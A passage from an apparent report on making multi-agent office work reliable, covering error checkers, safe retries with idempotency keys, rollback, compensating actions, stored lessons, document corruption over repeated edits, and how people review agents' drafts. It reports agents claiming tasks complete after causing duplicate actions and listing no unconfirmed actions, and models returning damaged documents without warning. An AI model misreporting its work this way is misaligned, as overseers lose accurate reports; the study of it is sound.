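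Real checkers can be worse on both counts. Rahman and colleagues asked the six models to decide whether whole runs had failed. On 600 software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82.0% of the failures, but the published figures imply that it also rejected about 55% of the correct runs. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 31.7% of the failures and rejected about 17% of the correct runs. Applied to the 100 drafts, their rates give the following results:

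| Checker | Wrong drafts accepted | Good drafts accepted | Share of accepted drafts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Assumed: catches 30%, rejects 10% of good drafts | 14 | 72 | 16.3% |
| Assumed: catches 70%, rejects 10% of good drafts | 6 | 72 | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6's rates on software runs | 13.7 | 66.4 | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.5's rates on software runs | 3.6 | 36.2 | 9.0% |

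A checker with GPT-5.5's rates would remove most of the errors, but it would also discard more than half of the good work. Both models' rates might differ for invoices, because comparing a short table with a contract is easier than reading a long software run. Newer models may also do better.

A single summary score can hide these differences. Rahman and colleagues report F1, a measure that combines the share of failures a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The best F1 was 69.9% for software and 88.2% for command-line work. But a checker that rejected every run would have scored about 67.5% and 85.7%, because so many of the runs in the test had failed. Anyone buying a checking tool therefore needs to know both how many wrong results it catches and how many good ones it rejects.

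A second checker helps only with errors that the first one misses. If M₁ and M₂ are the events that the first and second checkers miss an error, the chance that both miss it is

P(M₁ and M₂) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁)

Suppose each checker misses 30% of errors on its own. If their misses are independent, both miss 9%, and only 1.8 of the 20 wrong drafts get through. If the second checker misses 80% of the errors that the first one missed, both miss 24%, and 4.8 wrong drafts get through. The second checker also rejects 10% of the 72 good drafts that remain, leaving about 65. The share of accepted drafts that are wrong would fall from 7.7% with one checker to 2.7% with two if their misses are independent, but only to 6.9% if their misses overlap this much.

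The company can measure a checker by planting errors in old reconciliations whose correct results it knows. The errors should resemble those its agents make, such as a misread contract or an outdated order, because a checker that catches every misplaced decimal point may still miss a misread contract. The checker should also see enough correct drafts to show how many it wrongly rejects. If it caught 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. Across that interval, with the other assumptions unchanged, between 5% and 11% of the accepted drafts would still be wrong.

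## Repairing errors and resuming the work

When a check finds a wrong line in the supplier report, the agents still have to put it right and carry on. They have five kinds of repair available, listed here from the cheapest to the most expensive:

| Repair | What it restores | What it leaves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retry: repeat the failed action | Nothing, but it works if the obstacle was temporary, such as an overloaded server | A mistaken action stays mistaken, and one that had secretly succeeded happens twice |
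| Replan: look for another route to the goal | Nothing, but later steps may avoid the obstacle | Damaged files and records, and any false belief behind the old plan |
| Rollback: return to a saved point | Files and, in some systems, the agent's own context | Emails, payments and other effects outside the saved area |
| Compensating action: offset what nobody can undo | Money or obligations, at least in part | Lost time, and whatever other people did in the meantime |
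| Handover: ask a person | Nothing until the person acts | Work that depends on the answer has to wait |

### How often agents repair their own errors

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 runs in which agents browsed the web, edited documents and spreadsheets, or worked across several programs. Two language models labelled the errors and three researchers checked every label. The agents repaired 725 of the 1,403 errors without help. They repaired 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks, with a median of two steps from error to repair, and 32.8% on web tasks, with a median of three steps.

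The medians cover only errors that the agents repaired, and some repairs took far longer, up to 78 steps on the desktop and 48 on the web. When agents visibly recognised an error, they usually did so within about one step, but the time they took to repair it varied more. In another 172 cases, the error disappeared as the agent carried on, with no sign that the agent had noticed it.

Many of these errors were easy to see. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar. It noticed the mistake one step later and reopened the airline's website three steps after that. A wrong rule for delivery charges is much harder to see, so the invented company should not expect its agents to repair half of such errors.

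Duan and colleagues also compared repairs with results in 727 runs that contained errors. The agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they repaired every error, 18.0% where they repaired some, and 20.6% where they repaired none. One remaining error may be enough to make a task fail, which would explain why partial repair was no better than none. But the figures do not show that repairs cause success, because errors in easy tasks are easier to repair and the tasks themselves are easier to complete. Runs with partial repair must also contain at least two errors, so they may have involved harder tasks.

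Another of their findings has the same problem. After repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of those of a different type. The agents may have learned from the first repair, or that type of error may have been easy for them.

Agents repair many of their errors within a few steps, so stepping in at once can waste a person's time. Duan and colleagues therefore built ReCoF, a program that predicts which errors an agent will fail to repair. It uses the task, up to five recent steps, patterns from past repairs and another language model's judgement. Depending on the agent's model, ReCoF identified 59 to 75% of the errors that stayed unrepaired, and about 70 to 72% of its warnings were correct. Asking a language model directly for a prediction identified 44 to 57% of the unrepaired errors.

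ReCoF cannot replace error detection, because the researchers gave it the location of each error. They also did not act on its warnings, so it is unknown whether doing so would have saved any runs. The test used older models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 for the desktop runs, and GPT-5 for the web runs. Current models may well do better, since on tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4% and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet 43.8%.

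### Repeating an action that may have worked

In an invented example, the company now lets an agent send emails that a buyer has approved. One is a notice to a supplier of packing tape that it invoiced 60 rolls but delivered only 50. The agent gives the send command and gets a timeout after 30 seconds. The email may not have been sent, it may have been sent but the confirmation lost, or it may still be in the mail system's queue.

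Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, set out when an agent may repeat such an action. Either the receiving system must guarantee that a repetition has no second effect, or reliable evidence must show that the first attempt has ended without any effect and cannot take effect later. A timeout provides neither. The table shows how many emails the tape supplier would receive:

| What the agent does next | Email never left | Email sent, confirmation lost | Email still in the queue |
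|---|---|---|---|
| Sends again with the same request identifier | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sends again with a new identifier or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Checks the Sent folder at once and sends again if the email is missing | 1 | 1, or 2 if the folder is out of date | 2 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A request identifier, or idempotency key, is a code that the sender attaches to a request. The receiving system stores the code with the result. If the same code arrives again, the system returns the stored result instead of repeating the action. This works only if the system supports identifiers and has not deleted the code.

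Without such support, the agent has to check before it repeats anything. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in 25,930 runs with simulated services for mail, billing and other work. When an action had succeeded but its confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked first. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. But when the request was still on its way, the strongest models found no trace of it and sent it again, which caused a duplicate in 56% of runs.

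Waiting before checking helps only if the agent waits long enough:

earliest safe check = time of the request + longest possible processing time + delay of the Sent folder

In Li's main test, late requests took effect after 90 seconds, and searches of the Sent folder were 120 seconds out of date. An agent therefore had to wait 210 seconds to be sure whether a late request had taken effect. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a late request still caused a duplicate. Almost all of them were using records that updated with a delay, and they allowed for that delay but not for the time the request itself still needed.

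If the processing time has no known limit, an agent can never wait long enough to be sure that a request was lost. Li proves this by comparing a lost request with a very slow one. The two look identical until the slow one takes effect, so an agent that always eventually repeats the lost request will also repeat a sufficiently slow one. In a test with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, agents that waited up to an hour executed every action exactly once in 84% of runs, and a run took 50 minutes on average. With identifiers attached by the harness on every service, the figure was 94% and a run took a minute and a half.

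An out-of-date Sent folder can be worse than none. The strongest models duplicated 31% of actions whose records updated with a delay, but only 13% of actions they could not check. When they could not check, they usually asked a person.

Agents use identifiers readily when a service accepts them. After Li added support to every service, agents attached identifiers in 98% of runs with a fault, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 late requests that agents repeated with the original identifier caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without an identifier or had changed the identifier when retrying, for instance by adding "-retry1".

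Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, found the same dependence on the receiving system. They ran every task twice, once undisturbed and once with a fault, which separates the ability to do a task from the ability to recover:

recovery rate = P(success with a fault, given success without one)

Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 together completed 79% of undisturbed tasks. When a confirmation got lost and the agent simply tried again, the recovery rate was 21%. Using identifiers raised the rate to only 33%, because just three of the 12 services recognised them. When all 12 recognised them, the rate reached 97%.

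These models did much worse with simple retries than the strongest models in Li's experiment, probably because Sah and colleagues' retry method repeated a failed call up to three times after any error, without checking first. Li saw a similar effect when the software around the model retried automatically. The share of runs in which every action was done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The invented company should therefore switch off automatic retries for sending email, but it can keep them for reading an invoice.

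The best repair also depends on when the fault occurs. Sah and colleagues compared faults at three points in four workflows, again with the two newer models. The table shows the recovery rates.

| Method | Before the change begins | Partway through the change | After the change, before confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the action | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Repeat with an identifier | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
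| Check, then repeat | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

None of the services in these four workflows recognised identifiers, so the second row shows how little identifiers help when the receiving system ignores them. Half-finished changes were the hardest to repair. Checking helped in only one workflow, where the agent could see that it had already set up a new service and only had to redirect the traffic. In the others, the agent could not see the partial change or had no permitted way to repair it. Likewise, if the company's order system fails after changing an order number but before updating the linked delivery record, an agent needs to see both records and have permission to correct the delivery record.

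### Why a rewritten request gets past duplicate detection

The harness can calculate identifiers automatically. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, use this formula:

k = hash(agent, type of action, content, time period)

A hash is a code that a program calculates from data. The same data always gives the same code, but changing a single word almost always gives a different one. This is a problem with language models, which rarely word an email the same way twice. If the first version reads "You invoiced 60 rolls, but we received 50" and the second "We received only 50 of the 60 rolls on your invoice", the two get different codes and the system sends both.

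The code can also change when the wording stays the same. If the harness recalculates it for every attempt, a retry in the next time period or by a different agent gets a new code. This matters in a self-organising group because one agent may take over another's unfinished work.

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent returns to a saved point after making a bank transfer. In all ten trials, the agent made the transfer again with a new reference number. The simulated bank accepted it as a separate payment because its duplicate detection could recognise only repeated reference numbers. No duplicates occurred in ten trials in which the agent did not return to a saved point.

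An identifier can also be too broad. Sah and colleagues calculate theirs from the task and the details of the request, so two identical requests within a task get the same identifier. If the tape supplier were ten rolls short on two deliveries and neither email mentioned an invoice number, the system would treat the second complaint as a duplicate and not send it.

A better identifier describes the purpose of the action, such as "invoice 2207, first complaint about quantity". The harness should create the identifier when the buyer approves the email and store it with the approved text outside the agent's context. On a retry, the harness should send the stored text and identifier unchanged. Li similarly recommends that each intended action have one fixed identifier and that the harness replace any new one the model supplies.

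Letting the model choose which identifier to reuse is risky even when it has the right one. In *RetryBench*, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid identifier in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt also contained an invalid one labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the invalid one was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two stronger models chose correctly every time.

If the mail system does not recognise identifiers, the company's outbox can at least reject a second copy of the same complaint. Its connection to the mail system may still fail, leaving it unclear whether a message was sent. The outbox should then mark the message "unknown" and leave the decision to the buyer, who can phone the supplier.

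### Changing the plan but keeping the mistake

Replanning helps when the agents have the right goal and facts but meet an obstacle. If the order system is down, for example, they can reconcile the invoices that need only delivery records and leave the rest for later. Replanning does not help when they keep a false belief, as agents typically did in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied.

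Suppose the invented company's agents believe that every charge missing from an order is an overcharge. A reviewer rejects their email to the box maker because it cites no agreement, so the agents cite the general purchasing terms. When the reviewer objects that the terms do not mention delivery, the agents ask for a credit note instead. In all three plans, they ask the box maker for €120 that the company owes it.

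Some assumed numbers show how much this limits replanning. If every plan has a 60% chance of success and failures are independent, at least one of three plans succeeds in 93.6% of cases:

1 − 0.4³ = 0.936

Now suppose that a false belief makes every plan fail in 20% of cases, while in the other 80% each plan has a 75% chance of success. A single plan still succeeds 60% of the time, but three plans succeed in only about 79% of cases:

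0.8 × (1 − 0.25³) ≈ 0.79

Making more plans cannot raise this above 80%. After two failures, the agents should therefore list the assumptions both plans share and test them before making a third. In the box maker's case, they would withdraw the claim that the €120 is an overcharge, check the contract or ask purchasing, and then recheck every other invoice where they applied the same rule.

### Going back to a saved point

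A rollback can remove both the damage and the reasoning that led to it. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that works as follows:

1. At each decision, the system saves the agent's context and any changes to its files.
2. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point from a list that summarises what happened after each one.
3. It writes a note on the failed attempt, such as which assumption turned out to be false.
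4. The system restores the files and the context from that point and adds the note.
5. The agent continues from there.

They tested it on 82 software engineering assignments, each with several related requirements. After every submission, a program told the agent the first requirement that its work did not meet. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the assignments by simply continuing after errors and 87.8% with rollback. The researchers then removed one part of the system at a time:

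| What happens after an error | Assignments completed |
|---|---|
| The agent continues without rollback | 62.2% |
| Files and context go back, and the note remains | 87.8% |
| Files go back, but the failed reasoning stays in the context | 65.9% |
| Files and context go back, but without a note | 51.2% |
| Context goes back, but the files do not | 43.9% |

Leaving the failed reasoning in the context removed most of the benefit, which fits the problem with replanning. Restoring only the context was worse than not rolling back at all, presumably because the files no longer matched what the agent remembered. Without a note, the agent could repeat the same mistake.

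In one assignment, the agent had to repair a program for astronomical images and make a catalogue without changing six deliberately damaged test files. It ran the catalogue tool with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. An agent that continued from there made new damaged files, which the program correctly rejected, but they were not the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning recovered the originals but lost its repairs to the program, and it failed in 26 attempts. With rollback, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the tool, changed the setting and finished the assignment.

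The invented company could have the same problem if an agent regenerated the invoice table and deleted the clerk's handwritten comments. The agent could write plausible new comments, but only a saved copy would restore the clerk's own.

Restarting can also work less well than continuing. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 completed 78.7% of tasks by continuing, 83.1% with rollback, and only 70.8% when it restarted with notes on earlier attempts. The gain from rollback was much smaller here than on the 82 assignments, where Zhuang and colleagues found that it helped most in long runs. That is encouraging for a report that takes hundreds of steps.

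Rollback depends on detecting the failure first. The engineering tests did this for the agent after every submission. A group of agents also needs separate folders or a history of who changed what. Otherwise, restoring a shared folder to its ten o'clock version would delete the good work other agents had done since.

The system restores only files in the agent's workspace. An agent that goes back to a point before it sent an email no longer remembers sending it. The record of sent messages and their identifiers must therefore survive every rollback, and the agent should read it before it continues.

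### Compensating actions and handover

If the box maker has already received the wrong demand, a second email should withdraw it and confirm that the company will pay the €120. Before that email goes out, the agents need to stop any reminder that is due and correct the invoice table. Otherwise, the box maker may receive a reminder after the demand has been withdrawn.

A compensating action can never completely restore the earlier state. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even after a refund, because the customer still paid twice for a while. The compensating action can also go wrong. It may time out, in which case it needs its own identifier. It may also refund the original charge instead of the duplicate, a mistake Li checks for when grading.

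There is little evidence on how well agents perform compensating actions. Sah and colleagues left them out of their main comparison because the agents did not have one prepared for each action, and they did not test faults during compensation. The company should write down the compensating actions before the first run. For a corrected order number, this might be to restore the old number and inform anyone who has used the new one. For a demand for money, it would be to withdraw the demand with the buyer's approval.

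Some errors need a person from the start because only a person has the missing information, such as what was agreed by phone. A useful handover states what the agents wanted to do, what they have already done, what they checked and what they still do not know. In the case of the tape supplier, it might read: "We gave the command to send the complaint about invoice 2207 at 10:04 but received no confirmation. At 10:08 it was not in the Sent folder. Before we send it again, please find out whether it arrived."

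The company cannot rely on an agent to report its unconfirmed actions. In Li's experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had caused a duplicate, and in 80% they also listed no action as uncertain. The harness should therefore compile the list of unconfirmed actions from its own records.

Telling agents that software will handle the uncertainty can also discourage them from asking for help. Li tested a safeguard that included a message telling the agent that the software would check before any repeated action. With this safeguard, GPT-6 Sol asked a person about late requests in 3% of runs, compared with 12% without it. Its duplicates rose from 50% to 71% because the safeguard could not detect requests that were still in transit.

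### Learning from failed runs

The simplest way for an agent to learn from a failure is to store a lesson in text. The notes in AgentRewind do this within a single run, but it can also keep lessons for the next assignment. After the misunderstanding with the box maker, a useful lesson would be: "The order system does not contain every agreement on delivery charges. Check the contract, then ask purchasing."

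Another approach is to train the model to recover. Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, first measured how often the small model Qwen3-8B repaired its errors without such training. It made errors in 83.7% of runs, later repaired 18.7% of the wrong steps, and repaired every error in only 14.2% of the runs that contained any. Their training method then works in five steps:

1. The model attempts the same task several times.
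2. A program looks for points where the attempts diverged and led to different results, or where one attempt went round in a circle.
3. A stronger model compares the relevant parts and writes a hint about what to reconsider.
4. The system restores a saved state from after the questionable steps, and the model continues with the hint.
5. Training makes the new actions more likely if they led to a better result than the original attempt, and less likely if they led to a worse one.

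The strength of this adjustment depends on the difference between the new reward r′ and the old reward r. Dividing by σ, the spread of the estimated values of actions in the same batch, puts the differences on a common scale, and the result stays between −1 and 1:

A = clip((r′ − r)/σ, −1, 1)

The program removes the hint before it updates the model, so that the model learns to recover without one. Li and Cai report better average results on two tests of tool use than with the other training methods they tried. An office would find this method hard to copy because it needs saved states to return to and a program that scores each result. The company would therefore have to train its agents on simulated suppliers, and it would also need a model it can train.

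Agents in Meta-Team can learn by revising their roles and rules after each task, but this depends on correctly identifying why a task failed. Hao and colleagues tested ways of identifying the cause on 220 failed runs. One model that read the whole record did better than separate analyses of each agent's part on records of up to 128,000 tokens, but worse on longer records, even though these still fitted into its context. The best results came from analysing each agent's part separately and then exchanging the findings. After a long run on the supplier report, the company should therefore be wary of a lesson that comes from one model reading the whole record.

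A wrong lesson stored by the agents can do more harm than the original error because it affects every later run. Duan and colleagues cite earlier research which found that stored experience can pass errors on. In an invented example, the agents complain to a small supplier about a €35 delivery charge that the company had agreed to pay. The supplier refunds it to avoid an argument. The agents store the lesson that "suppliers refund unlisted delivery charges on request", and next month they send more unfounded complaints. Each refund seems to confirm the lesson, although the supplier is only giving in.

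The company can test a proposed lesson on old invoices before the clerk approves it. If the lesson would have led the agents to dispute 14 charges that the company rightly paid in the past three months, the clerk should reject it. The company should store each approved lesson with its evidence, the cases it applies to and a review date. The run record should list the lessons the agents used, so the clerk can find the affected invoices if a lesson turns out to be wrong.

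### What self-repair requires

An agent that repairs its own output needs the following, and the company can test each item with invented suppliers and a test mailbox:

- **Evidence from outside its own reasoning.** Plant a wrong total and see whether a check reports it before the next batch.
- **A link from each conclusion to its source.** Change an order during the run and see whether the agents revisit every line that used it.
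- **Saved points that include both files and context.** Damage a file, roll back and compare the result with the original.
- **A record of outside actions that survives a rollback.** Return the agent to a point just before it sent an email and count how many emails arrive.
- **One fixed identifier for each intended action.** Interrupt the connection after the send command, let a second agent take over and count again.
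- **Access to the records it has to repair.** Stop a change halfway and see whether the agent can find and finish the other half within its permissions.
- **A prepared compensating action for every action it cannot undo.** Send a wrong complaint to the test mailbox and check that the withdrawal names the right invoice and amount.
- **A limit on attempts and a person to ask.** Remove a contract that the agents need and see whether they stop and ask for it or invent its contents.
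- **A list of unconfirmed actions in the final report.** Suppress one confirmation and see whether the report mentions it.
- **A way to test and delete lessons.** Add a false one and find out how many invoices it affects before someone removes it.

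## Reviewing the finished drafts

After the agents have checked and repaired their own work, the clerk at the invented company receives a table of 400 invoices, a 12-page report and about 30 draft emails. He has to decide whether they are reliable. Reading the report through is not enough, because a document that agents have damaged often looks as finished as a correct one.

### What repeated editing does to a document

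Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested how well 19 language models preserve documents over a long series of edits. Their test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 types of document, including ledgers, recipes, subtitles and Python programs. It contains 310 sets of real documents, each with five to ten editing tasks and related files that the tasks do not need.

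To judge an edit, researchers usually need a correct version for comparison, which someone has to write. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing every edit with an instruction that reverses it:

1. The model receives a document, such as the ledger of a non-profit organisation called Hack Club, and splits it into a separate file for each category of expense.
2. In a new session, the model receives these files, but not the original, and merges them into one ledger in order of date.
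3. A program compares the result with the original ledger. If the model made no mistakes, the two match.
4. The next pair of edits starts from this result, including any errors in it. A full run has ten pairs, or 20 edits.

The score after k edits is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

where s is the original document, ŝ is the document after k edits, and sim is a similarity between 0 and 1. The program breaks both versions into their parts before it compares them. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps count for 40% each and the tips for 20%. If the model changes 200 g of butter to 800 g, the score falls, but writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g makes no difference. The last column of the table shows how many runs lost at least ten points in a single pair of edits.

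| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 89.2% | 68.3% | Not reported |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The three strongest models lost about 25% on average, and the average for all 19 was about 50%. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a type of document if it still scores at least 98% after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready for 11 of the 52 types. Python was the only type for which most models were ready.

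For every model, at least 80% of the damage behind these averages came from large losses rather than gradual wear, and in other rounds the document often came back almost perfect. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no large loss in 62% of its runs. If the same rate applied to the invented company's reports, three independent trial runs would all avoid a large loss almost a quarter of the time (0.62³ ≈ 0.24), and the company might then wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

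The model returns a complete document with no warning that it contains errors. Damage from better models can be harder to see. For GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, 70 to 73% of the damage was missing content, which a reader may notice because the document shrinks. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, missing content made up only 22 to 27%. The rest was present but wrong, which is harder to notice because changing eight amounts in a 400-row table, for example, leaves the number of rows the same.

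GPT-5.4 did worse on longer documents, scoring 91.4% on those of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those of about 10,000. Its score in the main test rose from 71.5% to 77.8% without the unneeded files. In a smaller test, it scored 87.1% when it repeated the same edit and reversal ten times, but 66.9% when the tasks alternated. Scores tended to be lower on tasks that involved splitting, merging or classifying than on small local changes, although these correlations were weak. Agents working on the supplier report would do a lot of splitting and merging if they divided the invoices by supplier and later combined their results.

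Laban and colleagues gave four models a basic harness for reading files, writing files and running code. The models' scores after 20 edits were six points lower on average than without the harness. With it, the models had to process two to five times as much input, and they often rewrote whole files instead of using code to edit them.

### How far the test applies to office agents

The scores do not predict how much of a real report will be wrong. Nobody checked the documents between edits, and the harness was not an optimised office product. Half of the 20 edits only undid the other half. Office workers rarely ask for that, and the score does not show whether an error came from making an edit or from undoing it. The test may also overstate how well the models perform, because an edit is easier to reverse when the model has carried out only part of the instruction. Laban and colleagues found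 this in about one in six of the steps they examined for it.

In *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Microsoft Research, 2026), the researchers respond to the public discussion of their work. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and write that current products can reduce the damage with verification loops, coordination software and specialised tools. This is plausible, since external checks catch some of the errors that agents miss in their own work. But the researchers give no measurements of how much such products help, and Microsoft sells them.

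Nobody seems to have rerun the test with newer models yet. They would probably do better, since the tested version of GPT-4o scored 14.7% and that of GPT-5.4, released only 16 months later, scored 71.5%. The problem also seems to affect agents that work on ordinary office files. *DocOps* (2026), a later test, reports that agents editing documents in their native formats did substantially worse as tasks became longer and required them to keep track of more changes.

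### A report with invented sources

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The contract was worth A$439,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic papers that do not exist and contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune.

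Deloitte said in a letter, which the Department of Finance later released, that its team had used AI for two small publishing tasks just before delivery. The team used it to shorten an existing summary of a court case, and to complete and format the citations using the team's full list of sources, the draft citations and a style guide. Deloitte had trained its staff to check all AI output against the source material, but their review corrected only some of the errors.

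People outside the project found the rest. A welfare academic contacted a journalist, according to emails from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, and on 22 August the Australian Financial Review asked Deloitte about four suspect sources. Two were books with the same author, publisher and year. Deloitte then rechecked the report, found more errors and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

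The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) replaced the report with a version dated 26 September, which it said contained a small number of corrections to references and footnotes. The department's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) lists another corrected version, from 3 February 2026.

A reviewer could easily miss the invented references because they looked complete, with an author, a title and a publisher. Trying to find the books would have exposed them, and so would comparing the finished citations with the team's source list, if that list was sound.

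Catching the invented quotation required a different check, which was to search the judgment for the quoted words. Storyboard18 calls the court case itself fabricated, but Deloitte's letter gives its Federal Court file number, so a reviewer who only looked up the case would have found it and might have been satisfied.

### A procedure for the supplier report

The clerk could review the invented company's report in five steps:

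1. Compare the draft line by line with the last version that a person accepted, and find a reason for every change. In the table, a program should match the rows by invoice number, because otherwise a new sort order could make every row look changed.
2. Trace each figure in the report to its source. If page 3 gives €14,400 as the month's spending on boxes, the clerk should be able to find the invoices that add up to it.
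3. Open every reference, whether it is a contract, a delivery record or an email. Check that it exists and supports the claim, and search for any quoted words.
4. Recompute all totals from the ledger. Adding up the agents' table again would only confirm the agents' own figures.
5. Draw a random sample of the remaining entries and reconcile each one from the original records.

The comparison in step 1 should use the accepted version rather than the agents' previous draft, which may already contain the damage. The harness therefore has to keep the accepted version where the agents cannot change it. When there is no earlier version, the clerk can compare the invoice numbers, suppliers and amounts in the new table with an export from the ledger.

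A program can do most of steps 1 and 4, but steps 2 and 3 take a person's time. A clerk who looked only at the order would miss the box maker's unrecorded €120, so the buyer still has to check disputed amounts against the contract.

The company can also use DELEGATE-52's method to test a new kind of editing. It could have a model split a copy of last month's table by supplier and merge it again in a new session, then compare the result with the original. A mismatch would be a clear warning, but a match wouldn't prove that the split was correct, because a model can put invoices under the wrong suppliers and still merge them into the right table.

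### How many entries to sample

Suppose that w of N entries are wrong and the clerk draws n of them at random. The chance that the sample contains no wrong entry is

P(none) = C(N − w, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With eight wrong entries among 400, a sample of 125 misses all of them in 4.8% of cases, so the clerk has about a 95% chance of meeting at least one. A sample of 40, which sounds like a respectable 10%, would miss all eight in 43% of cases.

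| Wrong entries among 400 | Entries to draw for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 380 |
| 2 | 311 |
| 8 | 124 |
| 20 | 55 |
| 50 | 22 |

Sampling is good at catching a misread rule that affects 50 invoices, but very bad at catching a single costly mistake. The company should therefore check every entry where one mistake could do serious harm, such as each disputed amount, and sample the rest.

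The sample also has to be random. If the clerk takes the first 125 rows, he may see only suppliers whose names begin with A to F, and the agent that handled those suppliers may not have made the same mistakes as the others.

If eight of the 400 entries are wrong, a sample of 125 will contain 2.5 of them on average, so correcting only the errors in the sample would leave most of them in the batch. When the clerk finds a wrong entry, he should find out why it is wrong, have the agents recheck every other entry the same cause could have affected, and then draw a new sample. If he finds nothing wrong in the first 125, he can be about 95% confident that fewer than eight of the 400 entries are wrong, though some may still be.

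All of this assumes that the clerk recognises every wrong entry he sees. If he recognises only 80% of them, he needs to draw about 156 entries instead of 125.

The earlier calculation allowed 25 minutes of review for 40 invoices, or 250 minutes for the whole month. If the buyer checks the 30 disputed amounts separately, the clerk has 370 entries left to sample from. He would have to check 115 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one of eight errors. At a minute and a half each, this takes almost three hours and leaves a little over an hour for the other four steps. The procedure fits within the 250 minutes, but leaves no time to review a second report that month.

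### Why reviewers approve wrong drafts

People have long treated good writing as a sign of careful work. In the opinion piece *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that reviewers of academic papers should now mostly ignore the writing, because anyone can produce competent prose with AI. The argument also applies to office documents. An agent can write a clear paragraph about a supplier's overcharge without opening the contract, so a clear paragraph no longer suggests that someone has understood the contract.

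*Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a case in which researchers chose the papers that a model should cover. The AI-generated text seemed competent at first, but the researchers later noticed that the model had left out eleven of the assigned papers. Gaps like this are hard to see in a fluent text because nothing on the page shows what is missing, so someone has to compare the text with the list of what it should contain.

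There is less experimental evidence on this kind of over-reliance. The field experiment *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, found that knowledge workers using AI performed worse on tasks beyond the model's abilities. It appeared in a journal in 2026, but the first version dates from 2023, so the models were much older. The participants were also using AI to do a task, not checking a draft that agents had finished. It therefore remains uncertain how often a trained reviewer approves a wrong office report because it reads well.

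The company can measure this for its own reviewers. It could tell the clerk that some drafts will contain planted errors, add five to a copy of the table and count what share of those in his sample he recognises. That share would replace the assumed 80% in the sampling calculation. It may also help if the clerk reconciles each sampled invoice from the original records before he looks at the agents' answer, so that he has his own answer to compare it with.

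### When drafts outnumber reviewers

Even careful reviewers have limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to double their output with AI within a year. The researchers counted pull requests, which are proposed software changes that colleagues usually review before the company adopts them.

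| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | Baseline | 3.1 times as many |
| Number of reviewers | Baseline | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

If all the figures share the same baseline, people reviewed more pull requests in total but also left more unreviewed. For every 100 earlier pull requests, there were later about 310. People reviewed about 211 of these, up from 89, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Reviews also became less thorough. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

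He et al. found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and bug fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. These measures would miss many defects, though, and some problems take longer to appear. The study had no randomised comparison, so other changes at the company may explain part of the shift in reviewing.

Automated tests catch some errors in programs, but office work offers less of this feedback, so unread drafts may be more dangerous than unread code. But the number of drafts does not always grow when agents work faster. The invented company, for example, receives 400 invoices a month regardless of its agents' speed. The company in the study is an extreme case because it had unlimited AI budgets and a public target for output.

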